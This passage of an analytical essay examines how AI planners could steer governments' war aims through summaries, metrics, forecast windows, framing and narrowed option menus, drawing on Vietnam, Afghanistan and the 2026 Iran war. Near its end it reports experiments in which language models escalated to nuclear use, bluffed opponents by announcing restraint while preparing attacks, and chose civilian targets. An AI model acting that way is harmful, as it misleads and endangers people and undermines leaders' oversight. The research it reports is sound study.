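Changes in tone can also alter choices. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, an account of the study by Alessa and colleagues, the models changed the sentiment of the reviews they summarised in 26.5 percent of cases. The researchers picked extreme examples, such as a negative review that became positive, and showed either the summary or the original to 70 people. Among those who read summaries, 84 percent said they would buy the product, compared with 52 percent of those who read originals. Because the examples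 were extreme, the gap shows how much a changed tone can matter but is little guide to how often it does. Models do not always make things sound better. In an earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), the most common changes to news interviews were from negative to neutral and from neutral to negative.

### Body counts in Vietnam, strike counts in Iran

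Leaders cannot follow thousands of reports, so they follow a few numbers. In *Strategic Assessment in War* (1997), the political scientist Scott Gartner argues that each organisation in a war judges its progress by a small set of indicators and reconsiders its strategy when one of them begins to change quickly. Two organisations that watch different indicators can reach opposite conclusions about the same war. If Gartner is right, an AI planner that chose the indicators would largely decide when leaders reconsider their strategy.

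In Vietnam the American command hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. The war had no steady front line to track, so the count of enemy dead became the command's best-known measure of progress. To know when losses would exceed replacements, the command also needed to know how many enemies there were. In 1967 CIA analysts concluded that the official total, just under 300,000, was far too low, mainly because it undercounted part-time village militia. They thought the true figure might be nearer half a million.

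The command answered that the militia were poorly armed and did not belong in a count of military forces. The analysts replied that militia members laid many of the mines and booby traps that killed Americans. The national intelligence estimate of November 1967 left the militia out and gave a total of less than 250,000. Victory by attrition looked within reach against a force of that size, but not against one of half a million.

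Just Security describes the undercount as systematic and says its purpose was to show progress, but the motive remains disputed. General William Westmoreland, who led the command, sued CBS over a 1982 documentary that alleged deliberate deception, and dropped the suit in 1985 before a verdict. Whatever the motive, a defensible decision about whom to count made the existing political aim look achievable.

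American officials also measured progress in the 2026 war with Iran by the number of targets struck, at least in public. On the fourth day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, claimed decisive progress (Olay, *Four Days In, Hegseth, Caine Say U.S. Making Decisive Progress in Iran*). In a Pentagon briefing that Small Wars Journal (2026) published on 10 March, the speaker said that Central Command "continues to make progress" and then that it had struck more than 5,000 targets. Three days later Hegseth put the total above 15,000, according to PBS News' *Hesgeth says more than 15,000 enemy targets have been hit* (2026). His figure probably included Israeli strikes, since Stanley later gave Congress a smaller total for the whole American campaign.

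Hegseth also said on 13 March that Iranian missile fire had fallen by 90 percent. In early April he again reported a 90 percent fall since the start of the war, this time in missile attacks on American forces. If the two figures measure the same thing, missile fire hardly fell in the roughly three weeks between them. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* found that Iranian launches dropped rapidly after the first four days and then rose slightly. A comparison with the opening salvos can still show a large drop after missile fire has stopped falling.

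The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hegseth’s claims about Iran war contradict reality, officials say* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post story, quotes an unnamed American official who called launch numbers "a dumb metric" for Iran's strength. Kelly Grieco, an analyst at the Stimson Center, said the share of Iranian projectiles that hit their targets had risen. A Pentagon spokesman called scrutiny of Hegseth's messaging "lies and propaganda", and the White House said President Trump had always had the full picture.

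A count of strikes also leaves out what survived. In April, Long War Journal's *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (2026) compared Caine's totals with the war's stated objectives. Caine said that American forces had attacked 90 percent of Iran's weapons factories, but not how many they had destroyed. He said they had sunk 90 percent of the regular fleet, yet Iran still held the Strait of Hormuz hostage. The Cipher Brief's *Half Measures and Maximum Risk in Iran* points out that damage assessment, too, records visible destruction but shows little about how well the enemy can recover.

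A president who judged the war by the fleet could declare victory and withdraw, while one who judged it by the strait might decide to reopen it by force or bargain for it. In late August, six months into the war, Scripps News' *After six months of war in Iran* (2026) reported no way out in sight, although Trump had repeatedly claimed that the war was won or a deal was nearly complete.

Officials presented strike counts and launch figures as evidence of success, but the sources do not show that these figures changed anyone's aims or that an AI system chose them. AI may still have affected the strike count, since tools that help staffs find targets faster also let them strike more targets. A strike count that rises because the software is faster is a poor guide to whether the enemy is giving way.

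### Forecasts that favour a truce at three months and an offensive at eighteen

How far ahead a projection runs can determine which course of action looks better. Consider another invented war, in which a government can accept a truce on the present line or launch a large offensive. The planner forecasts that under a truce, border clashes would kill 150 soldiers a month for a year, after which the enemy, having rearmed, would attack and kill 2,000 a month. The offensive would lead to 2,500 deaths a month for three months, 500 a month for the next six and 100 a month after that.

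| Months counted | Soldiers killed after a truce | Soldiers killed in an offensive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 450 | 7,500 |
| 12 | 1,800 | 10,800 |
| 16 | 9,800 | 11,200 |
| 18 | 13,800 | 11,400 |

Over three months, the truce saves 7,050 more lives than the offensive. The offensive overtakes it in the seventeenth month, and by the eighteenth has saved 2,400 more lives than the truce. The planner uses the same forecasts for both periods. A cabinet that sees the three-month comparison will lean towards a settlement, while one that sees the eighteen-month comparison may decide that it must defeat the enemy.

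Any choice of time window can slant a projection. A short window leaves out costs that come late, while a long one depends on guesses about the distant future, in this case about an attack a year away. Human staffs often take the window from something outside the war, such as a budget year or an election. An AI planner may take it from its instructions or use a length common in the documents it was trained on.

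The choice of scenarios can reverse the result again. The offensive column covers only an offensive that works. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that it stalls and the army goes on losing 2,500 soldiers a month for all eighteen months, 45,000 in total. Expected deaths in the offensive then rise to 14,760 (90 percent of 11,400 plus 10 percent of 45,000), more than under the truce even if the enemy were certain to attack. A planner that never ran the stalled offensive would have recommended the option with more expected deaths.

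### A single probability

The truce column has its own hidden assumption, that the enemy is sure to attack after a year. Leave aside the stalled offensive, and let p be the chance of that attack. Without the attack, the truce costs 150 lives a month for eighteen months, or 2,700. The attack adds 11,100. The expected number of deaths is therefore

$$2{,}700 + 11{,}100\,p$$

The truce's expected deaths equal the offensive's 11,400 when p, the chance of an attack, is about 78 percent. If the planner puts that chance at 80 percent, the offensive comes out ahead by 180 lives. At 75 percent, the truce comes out ahead by 375. The attack will either come or not, so nobody could check afterwards which estimate was right. A reported range of 60 to 90 percent would show the president that the forecast does not settle the choice, while a single figure of 80 percent hides this.

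*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), by Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser, reports survey experiments on national security professionals. Those who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions than those who received them in words, and more interested in gathering further information. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those whose estimates were poor to begin with.

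So a leader who reads "80 percent" may well be more careful than one who reads "very likely", but that does not help if the number is wrong or the planner has left out its range of uncertainty. The experiments also used hypothetical decisions and estimates that did not come from AI systems, so they do not show how a leader would treat a precise number from an AI planner.

### Gains, losses and the starting point

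The wording of a forecast can favour one aim over another even when the information stays the same, which is called a framing effect. In the best-known demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72 percent took the certain option. Another group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. These options were the same as the first group's, but only 22 percent took the certain one.

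People in such experiments tend to avoid risk when an outcome looks like a gain and take risks when it looks like a loss. *Framing Matters* (2026) notes that researchers have linked the effect to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Whether an outcome looks like a gain or a loss depends on the reference point, the situation people compare it with.

For the president with the coastal province, a ceasefire on the present line gains the port and the road if the planner compares it with the day before the army's assault. If the comparison is with the border before the war, the same ceasefire loses 65 percent of the province's land. The second version makes a ceasefire look like a defeat and a risky new offensive look like the only way to avoid it. No planner can avoid this choice altogether, because "keep the port" and "give up the hills" each imply a starting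 point. (Whether a given choice is manipulative is a separate question.)

More information might weaken the effect of gain and loss wording, but the evidence is weak. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) gave students a risky choice and let them open cards with more facts. Students who opened at most one card showed a 19-point gap between the gain and loss wordings, while those who opened more showed no clear difference. But the students chose how many cards to open, so those who opened more may have been more careful to begin with. A president who reads only the two-page assessment is closer to the students who opened at most one.

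The same study found that language models can respond to framing too. Two of the six models kept framing gaps of 28 to 66 points even when they could open cards. Ge and colleagues (2026), cited in the study, found that reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) were largely unaffected, so the weakness probably varies widely between models. With a susceptible model, an officer who asks how to "avoid losing the hills" could get a riskier plan than one who asks how to "keep the port".

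### Forecasts that help to cause what they predict

A forecast of a war can change its course, because the people who read the forecast also run the war. The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, gave the example of a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it is failing and all withdraw their money.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to keep arming an ally that has a 70 percent chance of holding out with new weapons and a 20 percent chance without them. The cabinet will send the weapons only if the planner forecasts a better than even chance. A forecast of 70 percent would lead the cabinet to send them, and a forecast of 20 percent would lead it to send nothing, so either forecast would be accurate. Accuracy alone therefore gives no reason to prefer one forecast to the other, but the lower one would lead ministers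 to abandon the ally's survival as an aim. If the planner gave both figures, with and without the weapons, the cabinet would make that choice itself.

An AI planner's forecast can help cause the event it predicts. If it predicts that talks will fail, ministers may hold back the concession that would have made the talks succeed. If it predicts that the enemy is about to attack, the government may mobilise, and the enemy may take that as a reason to attack first.

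Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. If a planner warns that the enemy will break through in the north, and the army reinforces the north in time, the breakthrough doesn't happen and the warning looks wrong. A planner scored only on accuracy would lose points for its most useful warnings and gain them for bad news that nobody acted on. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, analyzes this problem mathematically for machine learning. It shows that repeated retraining can settle on forecasts that are accurate for the world they help to create, even when other forecasts would have led to better results. No public account describes an AI planner doing this in a war, and the effect would be hard to spot because nobody can see what would have happened under a different forecast.

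### Human staffs do this too

The strongest reason to doubt that AI adds a new problem is that human staffs already do all of this. The Vietnam command chose its own measure and its own definition of the enemy. People also leave out uncertainty when they report findings. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that around 30 percent of scientific findings become inflated as people pass them on through the media. On any single report, a model may do no worse than a tired staff officer.

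Some evidence suggests that models slant what they write more than people do. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) tested 27 systems on news summaries and found that several large language models framed their summaries more often than human writers did. The results varied considerably by model and topic, and none of the tests involved war reports. How a government would use a planner is a stronger reason for concern.

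The 1967 dispute about enemy strength arose because two organisations were counting. In 2026 officials could contradict Hegseth's claim that Iranian launches had hit a new low on 31 March because internal documents showed fewer launches on some earlier days that month. If the military staff, the intelligence agencies and the president's office all drew their figures from one planner, there might be no second count to check them against. According to Stanley, Maven already serves both the front line and the President.

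The speed of AI summaries makes them harder to check. Transportation Command's daily summary tool took over from people who had to read the reports to summarise them, and some of those people would have noticed the ambushes on the coast road. A planner that applies the same threshold for what to mention across every command will also drop the same kind of event everywhere.

The consistency of an AI model's slant may make the largest difference. Human officers slant their reports in different directions, so some of the slant cancels out. If twenty officers each write one part of an assessment and slant it at random, the average slant will typically be less than a quarter of one officer's. If one model writes all twenty parts, its slant stays at full size month after month. Leaders may also check a machine's work less carefully than a colleague's.

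But a consistent bias is also easier to find. An officer could give the planner the same 3,000 reports in a different order, or ask for a comparison with last month instead of the first week, and see whether the assessment still points the president to the same aim. That test would not work on a human staff, because they would remember what they wrote the first time.

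## How the menu of options can settle the aim

A planner draws up the menu of options, and each option serves some aim. If every option serves the same aim, the leader can only decide how to pursue it. An AI planner that builds the menu could therefore keep a government on its current aim before ministers have compared any plans.

### From the order to the shortlist

In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a design for software that could build a menu of options for a battlefield commander. They work at South Korean defence bodies and a university, and the paper does not test the design.

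The software first uses a language model to extract the mission from the order issued by higher headquarters. In the paper's example, the mission is to secure a hill and a road. Other programs combine the mission with data on the terrain, the enemy and the battalion's own forces to generate several feasible plans. The software tests each plan in a simulated battle against the enemy's most likely move. It then ranks the plans by their chance of success, expected losses and reliability, recommends one, and explains the ranking to the commander.

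Human staffs usually screen their plans before simulating them. American joint doctrine sets five tests. A plan must be adequate, meaning it can accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance, and feasible with the time and forces available. It must also have acceptable losses, differ from the other plans, and be complete. Park and colleagues' software applies the first two tests as it generates plans, by searching only for feasible ones that fit the mission.

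Screening options against the mission makes sense for a battalion, because its commander has no authority to give up the hill. It also protects leaders from a staff that would rather fight a different war. But Park and colleagues leave strategy out of their design because it involves diplomacy and politics. A strategic planner would take its mission from a president who can change it and needs to know what a different mission would require.

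In the invented war over the coastal province, the president wants the whole province back within a year. Suppose a planner generates six plans and keeps those with at least an even chance of achieving that.

| Plan | Chance of recovering the whole province in a year | Soldiers killed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assault by land and sea | 60% | 20,000 | Kept |
| Assault by land only | 55% | 22,000 | Kept |
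| Assault after two months of bombing | 50% | 17,000 | Kept |
| Blockade the enemy-held port | 10% | 4,000 | Dropped |
| Take the port and coast road, then negotiate | 0% | 8,000 | Dropped |
| Hold the present line while diplomats talk | 0% | 2,000 | Dropped |

The president now sees three options, and all of them are assaults. (The human staff in the earlier version of this story also offered the blockade and the present line, because it did not apply the aim so strictly.)

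Suppose the plan for the port and the road has a 90 percent chance of taking both. The assault by land and sea would kill 12,000 more people than that plan and have a 40 percent chance of failing to take the whole province. By Clausewitz's rule, the president should ask whether the rest of the province is worth the extra deaths and the risk of failure, but the menu no longer includes the plan needed to make that comparison.

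Even without the screen, a planner that ranked plans by their chance of recovering the whole province would put the port plan last, with a score of zero. Holding the line could fail even earlier, during the simulation, because a wargame that counts only captured ground cannot show what diplomats might win while the armies stand still.

### Why the other options matter

Each plan that stays on the menu also affects how appealing the others look. People often favour an option because it lies between two extremes, which psychologists call the compromise effect. In an experiment that Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky published in 1992, people choosing between a $170 camera and a $240 camera split evenly. A second group could also choose a $470 camera, which made the $240 camera the middle option. In that group 57 percent chose the $240 camera, 22 percent the cheapest and 21 percent the most expensive.

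A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than one of the others but not clearly worse than the rest. Adding one draws people towards the option that beats it. Simonson and Tversky offered people a choice between $6 and an elegant pen, and 36 percent took the pen. When they added a second, less attractive pen, only 2 percent chose it, but the share choosing the elegant pen rose to 46 percent.

In the table, the land-only assault is a decoy for the assault by land and sea, because it is less likely to succeed and would lose more lives. A planner could produce dozens of weaker variants like this without anyone meaning to push the president towards the stronger plan. Engineers could easily have the software delete any plan that another plan beats on every count. The compromise effect would be harder to remove, since any menu of small, medium and large campaigns has a middle option. If the planner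 added a plan to topple the neighbouring government, recovering the whole province would start to look moderate.

These experiments involved small consumer choices, and a war cabinet has far more reason to think carefully. The decoy effect is also fragile. Shane Frederick and colleagues reported in 2014 that it largely disappeared when people saw pictures of the options or tried them instead of reading numbers, though a planner's comparison table consists mostly of numbers. Choosing the middle option can also be sensible if the leader believes the staff honestly picked the extremes to mark the limits of what is reasonable. That belief would be mistaken if the staff picked them to make the middle look good.

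### Vietnam, November 1964

In late 1964 the United States was supporting South Vietnam against Communist insurgents backed by North Vietnam. The American aim, set by the presidential directive NSAM 288, was an independent, non-Communist South Vietnam. After insurgents shelled the American air base at Bien Hoa on 1 November and killed four Americans, President Johnson appointed a Working Group to study his options. William Bundy of the State Department led it, with members from the Defense Department, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services).

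The group started with a range of options. The papers it took up on 7 November included one from October with five options, three of which involved negotiation, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* in its documentary history, *Foreign Relations of the United States*. One option was to continue existing programmes but "wink at" talks between the Vietnamese sides.

The group also considered smaller aims and listed three fallback objectives. The United States could hold the situation together long enough to strengthen other parts of Asia. It could act forcefully enough to keep its reputation as an ally even if South Vietnam fell. It could also persuade other Asian countries that any failure was due to special local conditions. The fullest account is in *Military Pressures Against NVN* (North Vietnam), part of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the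 war.

Two practical plans could have followed from these objectives. One was to cap American personnel at a low number and build a stronger base elsewhere, possibly in Thailand. The other was to run a short, spectacular bombing campaign while publicizing the South Vietnamese government's incompetence, then negotiate for a neutral settlement. The group never developed either plan.

Vice Admiral Lloyd Mustin, who represented the Joint Chiefs, objected to including the fallback objectives. He gave their stated view as "We have no further fall-back position in Southeast Asia." Mustin called the talk of special local conditions sour grapes that other nations would see through. He thought losing South Vietnam would be an abject humiliation, and that a determined United States could make up for South Vietnam's lack of will to defend itself.

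The objectives stayed in the group's final paper, word for word, but the argument around them changed. Bundy's draft of 8 November had presented them as possible alternatives. It warned that the United States could guarantee a non-Communist South Vietnam only by committing itself to whatever it took to defeat North Vietnam, and probably China. The final paper, which Bundy and John McNaughton of the Defense Department drafted, discussed mainly the drawbacks of accepting the fallback. It no longer suggested that a smaller aim might have advantages. (The State Department's *Proceedings of the NSC Working Group on Vietnam, November 1–December 7*, the section of its history with the group's documents, shows that officials were still changing seven pages on 26 November.)

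Meanwhile, the three options for pursuing the existing aim grew more alike.

| Option | Early version | Late November version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Continue current operations, with reprisals and no negotiations | Adds low-level pressure on North Vietnam |
| B | Sustained heavy bombing, with talks probably unavoidable | Faster bombing, with longer resistance to talks |
| C | Limited pressure, with early talks and possible compromise | Stronger pressure, with full American demands at the outset |

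One State Department official complained that the tougher Option C barely differed from B. By the end of the month, all three options included pressure on the North and set terms for talks so unrealistic that they effectively ruled out early negotiations.

The Pentagon Papers raise the possibility that officials made B harsher partly to put off their superiors, but the documents do not establish whether they did. If they did, B had the same role as the $470 camera. The group recommended C, which it considered less risky than B and more likely than A to achieve at least part of the American aim.

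In their formal comments, the Joint Chiefs criticised the group for leaving withdrawal implicit and put it first on their own list of five alternatives, in rising order of intensity. They then said that only the two most forceful alternatives had a probability of achieving the existing aim, and objected to the group's option C because it allowed for settling for less. Withdrawal was now listed explicitly, but it was bound to be rejected because the Chiefs judged the alternatives by whether they could achieve that aim.

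The group was more lenient with the plans that served the existing aim. Its intelligence members doubted that bombing would break North Vietnam's will, because the insurgency's basic strength lay in the South. After Mustin called this assessment too negative, the group gave more weight to the military damage that bombing could do.

On 1 December Johnson approved more of the existing operations and, in principle, a later campaign of gradually increasing air strikes. The analysts concluded that the process had left him no real choice among viable options, and that the lack of other proposals had contributed as much to the decision as any compelling argument for bombing. They wrote with the later war in mind, so they may have judged the group too harshly.

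Others besides Mustin narrowed the menu. The analysts thought the White House had probably sent some guidance, though they could not say how much the group's idea of Johnson's wishes mattered. McNamara told Johnson that the Joint Chiefs were deeply involved in the planning and were writing comments on the drafts, according to Thomson's *Memorandum for the Record of a Meeting, White House*. Notes released by the CIA show that Secretary of State Dean Rusk, at a meeting on the group's papers, warned his colleagues not to back the president into a corner. But Rusk wanted Johnson to be able to decide step by step as events unfolded, which would not by itself have given him another aim to consider.

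A smaller aim returned in late January 1965, when McNaughton wrote that the objective was to contain China, not necessarily to save South Vietnam. That was close to the fallback position, yet he still recommended reprisal strikes on the North, which he thought would do little for the South Vietnamese government. Officials had developed the plan he was now using when the aim was still to save South Vietnam.

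### Afghanistan, autumn 2009

In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander in Afghanistan, wanted about 40,000 more troops for counterinsurgency, a strategy that protects the population to deprive insurgents of support. The options he gave President Obama also included roughly 80,000 and 15,000, which put 40,000 in the middle. A rival strategy, counterterrorism, would have focused on groups such as al-Qaeda and needed fewer troops. Choosing between the two strategies was partly a choice of aim. The Los Angeles Times' *Obama asks military for options* reported that Obama's advisers said he had to make that choice before settling the number. On 30 October he met the Joint Chiefs and asked for more options, some of them below 40,000.

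Press reports in November described four options, all with elements of counterinsurgency. On 11 November, at the eighth session of the review, Obama lost his temper. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, in an account excerpted by HuffPost, Obama had spent two months asking for choices that would limit American involvement and offer a way out, while his three top military advisers kept pressing for 40,000 troops. Woodward reported that everyone agreed two of the four options were not feasible, and that the other two were variations on the 40,000-troop plan. Obama later told aides that military leaders were "really cooking this thing in the direction they wanted."

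Obama had done some of the narrowing himself. At the end of September, he told his advisers that he wanted to take leaving Afghanistan "off the table", according to a New York Times reconstruction published that December. That makes it hard to fault the military for not offering him a withdrawal six weeks later.

Obama seems to have ruled out leaving, but after September he could still have chosen to pursue al-Qaeda with a modest force, and he was asking for options of that kind. Most of the options his commanders then gave him were versions of one plan. They may have acted in good faith, since a general who believes that 15,000 troops would fail has a professional reason not to recommend them, at least while the aim stays the same. Both accounts also rely on insiders who had reputations to protect.

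Obama was able to depart from the menu in part. He announced 30,000 more troops, with withdrawals to begin in July 2011, under a plan drawn up largely by Defense Secretary Robert Gates. Woodward reports that Obama also dictated his own terms, which stated that the mission was not a fully resourced counterinsurgency. Because Obama knew what was missing from the menu, he could narrow the aim without a ready-made option for it, though he still settled on a troop number close to the one the military wanted.

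### Would an AI planner widen the menu?

Software could produce options for several aims with little effort. The Working Group had about three weeks, and it left its fallback plans undeveloped. A language model could probably draft a plan for a low troop ceiling and a base in Thailand overnight, although a draft is far from a workable campaign. If human planners offered a narrow range of options mainly because planning takes time, AI would help a good deal.

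Time explains only part of what happened in these two cases. Mustin opposed the fallback objectives because he thought they were wrong, and Obama ruled out withdrawal in a sentence. A faster planner would have changed neither decision, but it might have helped with the other half of Obama's complaint. With its own planner in October 2009, the White House could have drafted a smaller mission without waiting for the Pentagon. It would still have needed the Pentagon's figures on troops and supplies, and the generals could still have called the result unworkable.

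The menu widens only if someone gives the planner more than one aim and lets it test each plan against the aim that plan serves. The planner also has to compare plans by measures that apply to all of them, such as lives, months and territory. In the coastal war, it could then show the president the best plan for each aim. Taking the whole province would have a 60 percent chance of success and lead to 20,000 deaths, taking the port and the road would have a 90 percent chance and lead to 8,000, and holding the present line would lead to 2,000. The president might still choose the assault, but would know how many more deaths to expect from the larger aim.

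A planner with one aim would not widen the menu of options, however many plans it produced. If it produced fifty assaults that differed only in route and timing, a president with time for three plans would see the top three assaults, all with the same aim. The requirement that plans differ would help only if it counted differences in aim, not just in route.

Training a planner on leaders' approval, if anyone tried it, could narrow the menu further. If earlier cabinets had rejected nine ceasefire plans out of ten, the planner would learn to stop offering ceasefires, even to a cabinet that would accept one. The Working Group may have left out options in the same way when it guessed at Johnson's views.

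A menu that offers several aims can still steer the choice among them. Whoever sets the largest and smallest aims also determines which one falls in the middle. On the Joint Chiefs' list of five alternatives in 1964, the middle one was their version of Option C, which they opposed. If a planner put toppling the enemy government at one end and surrender at the other, an assault with heavy losses could look like a sensible compromise.

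Governments also have a reason to keep some aims off paper. A list of the smaller aims a government would accept could ruin its bargaining position if the enemy obtained it, and allies might look for other protectors. Rusk told the meeting recorded in the CIA notes that Johnson was already disturbed by leaks about the Vietnam discussions. An AI planner that drafted fallback plans for every war would create many more such documents that could be stolen.

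One advantage of software over a committee is that it can record every plan it drops and the test each plan failed. In the coastal war, an aide could check that record and see that the software had rejected the port plan because it had no chance of recovering the whole province. The aide could then ask the president whether that was still the right test.

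## What experiments show about models' leanings and people's responses

An AI planner whose advice leans towards or away from force changes a government's aims only if the people who read the advice follow it. Researchers have tested both the leanings of models and the responses of people, mostly in separate experiments. Some give language models invented crises and record what the models recommend or do. Others give people advice, tell them whether it came from an algorithm or a human analyst, and record whether they take it. The results below come from laboratories and surveys, and most concern a single crisis, aircraft or strike rather than the aims of a war.

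### Escalation and cooperation in 400 scenarios

In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, published a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing how language models handle foreign policy. CSIS worked on it with Scale AI, the company that leads Thunderforge. According to CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, international relations scholars designed its 400 scenarios and more than 60,000 question-and-answer pairs.

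The models differed most over crises. Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, in *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, report that Llama 8B, Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2 chose to escalate, while Claude, GPT, Mistral and Llama 70B chose to de-escalate. Meta made both Llamas, so a model's developer is not a reliable guide to its leanings.

All eight models gave more escalatory advice to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China, which CSIS attributes to their training data. The test suggested earlier for telling a trained incentive from an inherited leaning assumed that an inherited leaning would push every cabinet the same way. But a model that had absorbed the usual accounts of how each country behaves could advise an American president to escalate and a Chinese leader to hold back in the same crisis, without having been rewarded for doing so. Comparing a model's advice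 to two cabinets therefore works as a test only if both govern the same country.

Outside crises, however, all of the models strongly preferred cooperation, especially for the United States and Britain. CSIS considers this a bias too, because it may reflect the diplomacy of past decades more than present rivalries. A planner with this bias could lead a government to accept a smaller aim than it needed to.

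Developers have since replaced all eight models, so the benchmark is now mostly of historical interest. But it established that models have leanings, that these vary with the country the model is advising, and that an outsider can measure them before anyone uses the model.

### What raises a model's invasion score

CSIS's results show which way models leaned but not which facts influenced their answers. To find out, Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, used a conjoint experiment, a method from survey research. In this kind of experiment, the researcher shows respondents many versions of one text that differ in a few details, then works out from the answers how much each detail affected them. In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, the main respondent was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model.

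Chupilkin wrote five invented wars modelled on recent ones, including a preemptive war over suspected weapons of mass destruction and an attack on a neighbour moving towards a rival alliance. The model plays the leader of a nuclear power. Its staff presents a plan, and analysts add seven facts, each set either high or low, which makes 128 versions of each war and 640 in all. Chupilkin ran each version 100 times, asking the model to rate from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely) whether the leader would order an invasion within a month.

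| Detail | High setting | Average change in score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic support | 65 percent | +25.6 |
| Chance of quick victory | 70 percent or more | +22.9 |
| International condemnation | Universal | −8.9 |
| Own military deaths, first month | 10,000 or more | −7.6 |
| Economic loss | 5 percent of GDP or more | −6.5 |
| Civilian deaths, first month | 10,000 or more | −5.7 |
| Window of opportunity | Closing soon | +1.1 |

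The model's average score was about 35, so it was not strongly inclined toward war. But strong support at home and a good chance of winning together added about 48 points, while all four costs together took off about 29. Civilian deaths had the smallest effect of the four. The costs lowered the score more when support at home was high, the reverse of what scholars usually assume about human leaders.

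In war planning, the chance of victory deserves the most attention because it is itself a projection. Suppose one model estimates the odds and another recommends a plan. If the first model's estimate is 70 percent when it should be 30, a recommender like GPT-4o mini would raise its invasion score by about 23 points, and its reasoning would look sound to anyone who checked only that step.

Chupilkin then ran the scenario of war over the drifting neighbour on four more models. The results support his claim of remarkable consistency less than he suggests. Domestic support and the chance of victory had the most influence on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, while international condemnation had the most influence on GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3.0. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored the invasion almost 8 points lower when victory was likely and 19 points higher when the window was closing, and Chupilkin suspects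 that it struggled with the scenario. Average scores ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. A ministry that swapped one of these models for another could get quite different advice from the same reports and instructions.

Each vignette presents a single plan, and in three of the five wars that plan is to seize a capital and install a new government. The experiment therefore measures how readily a model would carry out an aim that somebody else has chosen. Chupilkin did not ask the models to score alternatives such as a blockade or a settlement, so we can't tell whether a model that scored the invasion at 35 would have scored either of them higher or lower.

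### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, 21 games in all. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose from verbal descriptions of 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

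At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. No model chose to give way or withdraw, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply. The models also bluffed, announcing restraint while preparing an attack. They did this to opponents, so it is not evidence that a model would deceive the leader it advises.

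The most useful result for planning is that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 fared differently when a game had a deadline. Nine games had no deadline and twelve had one. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was passive and lost every game it played against another model. With one, it won 75 percent, and when it faced defeat at the deadline it was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline against the other two models, but only a third of those with one.

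Deadlines are common in war plans. In the invented war over the coastal province, the president's guidance was to recover the province within a year. If a planner responded to deadlines as GPT-5.2 did in the game, this one could make its advice more aggressive as the year ran out, and the president might take the change as a sign that the war itself had changed.

This evidence is limited. Judging by the percentages, Claude played only six games of each kind, and GPT-5.2 played four and eight. The scenarios differed in their stakes as well as their time limits, so the deadline may not explain the whole reversal. Payne also built in accidents that occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one, so the models did not choose every escalation.

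The models in the game also made the decisions, which planners don't do. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He worries that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. His experiment did not test whether a model that escalates as a player also recommends escalation as an adviser.

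### How much the options and the wording decide

CSIS found models that preferred cooperation, while Payne found models that nearly always escalated to nuclear use. Newer models may explain some of the difference, but the design of the experiments probably explains more. Payne's escalation ladder included many nuclear options, as did a 2024 simulation by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in which language models ran rival countries and tended to escalate. In more recent tests based on trade wars and tensions in the Arctic, models did not resort to nuclear weapons, but those tests gave them no nuclear options. The options given to an AI planner can shape its choices, just as the options given to a president shape the president's.

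The wording of prompts also affects how much models escalate. When Elbaum and Panter repeated Rivera's simulation in 2025 and added a prompt asking each model for its private thoughts about de-escalation, escalation fell substantially. Someone could easily make a similarly small change to a real planner's instructions, to encourage or discourage escalation, and a leader who saw only the finished briefing could not tell.

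Drinkall (2025) found in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* that models' leanings can also shift as a crisis goes on. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in three regions of the world with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three models chose some civilian targets. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. On Drinkall's scale, the civilian harm that the models accepted rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test that asked each model one question at the start of a war would have missed this rise.

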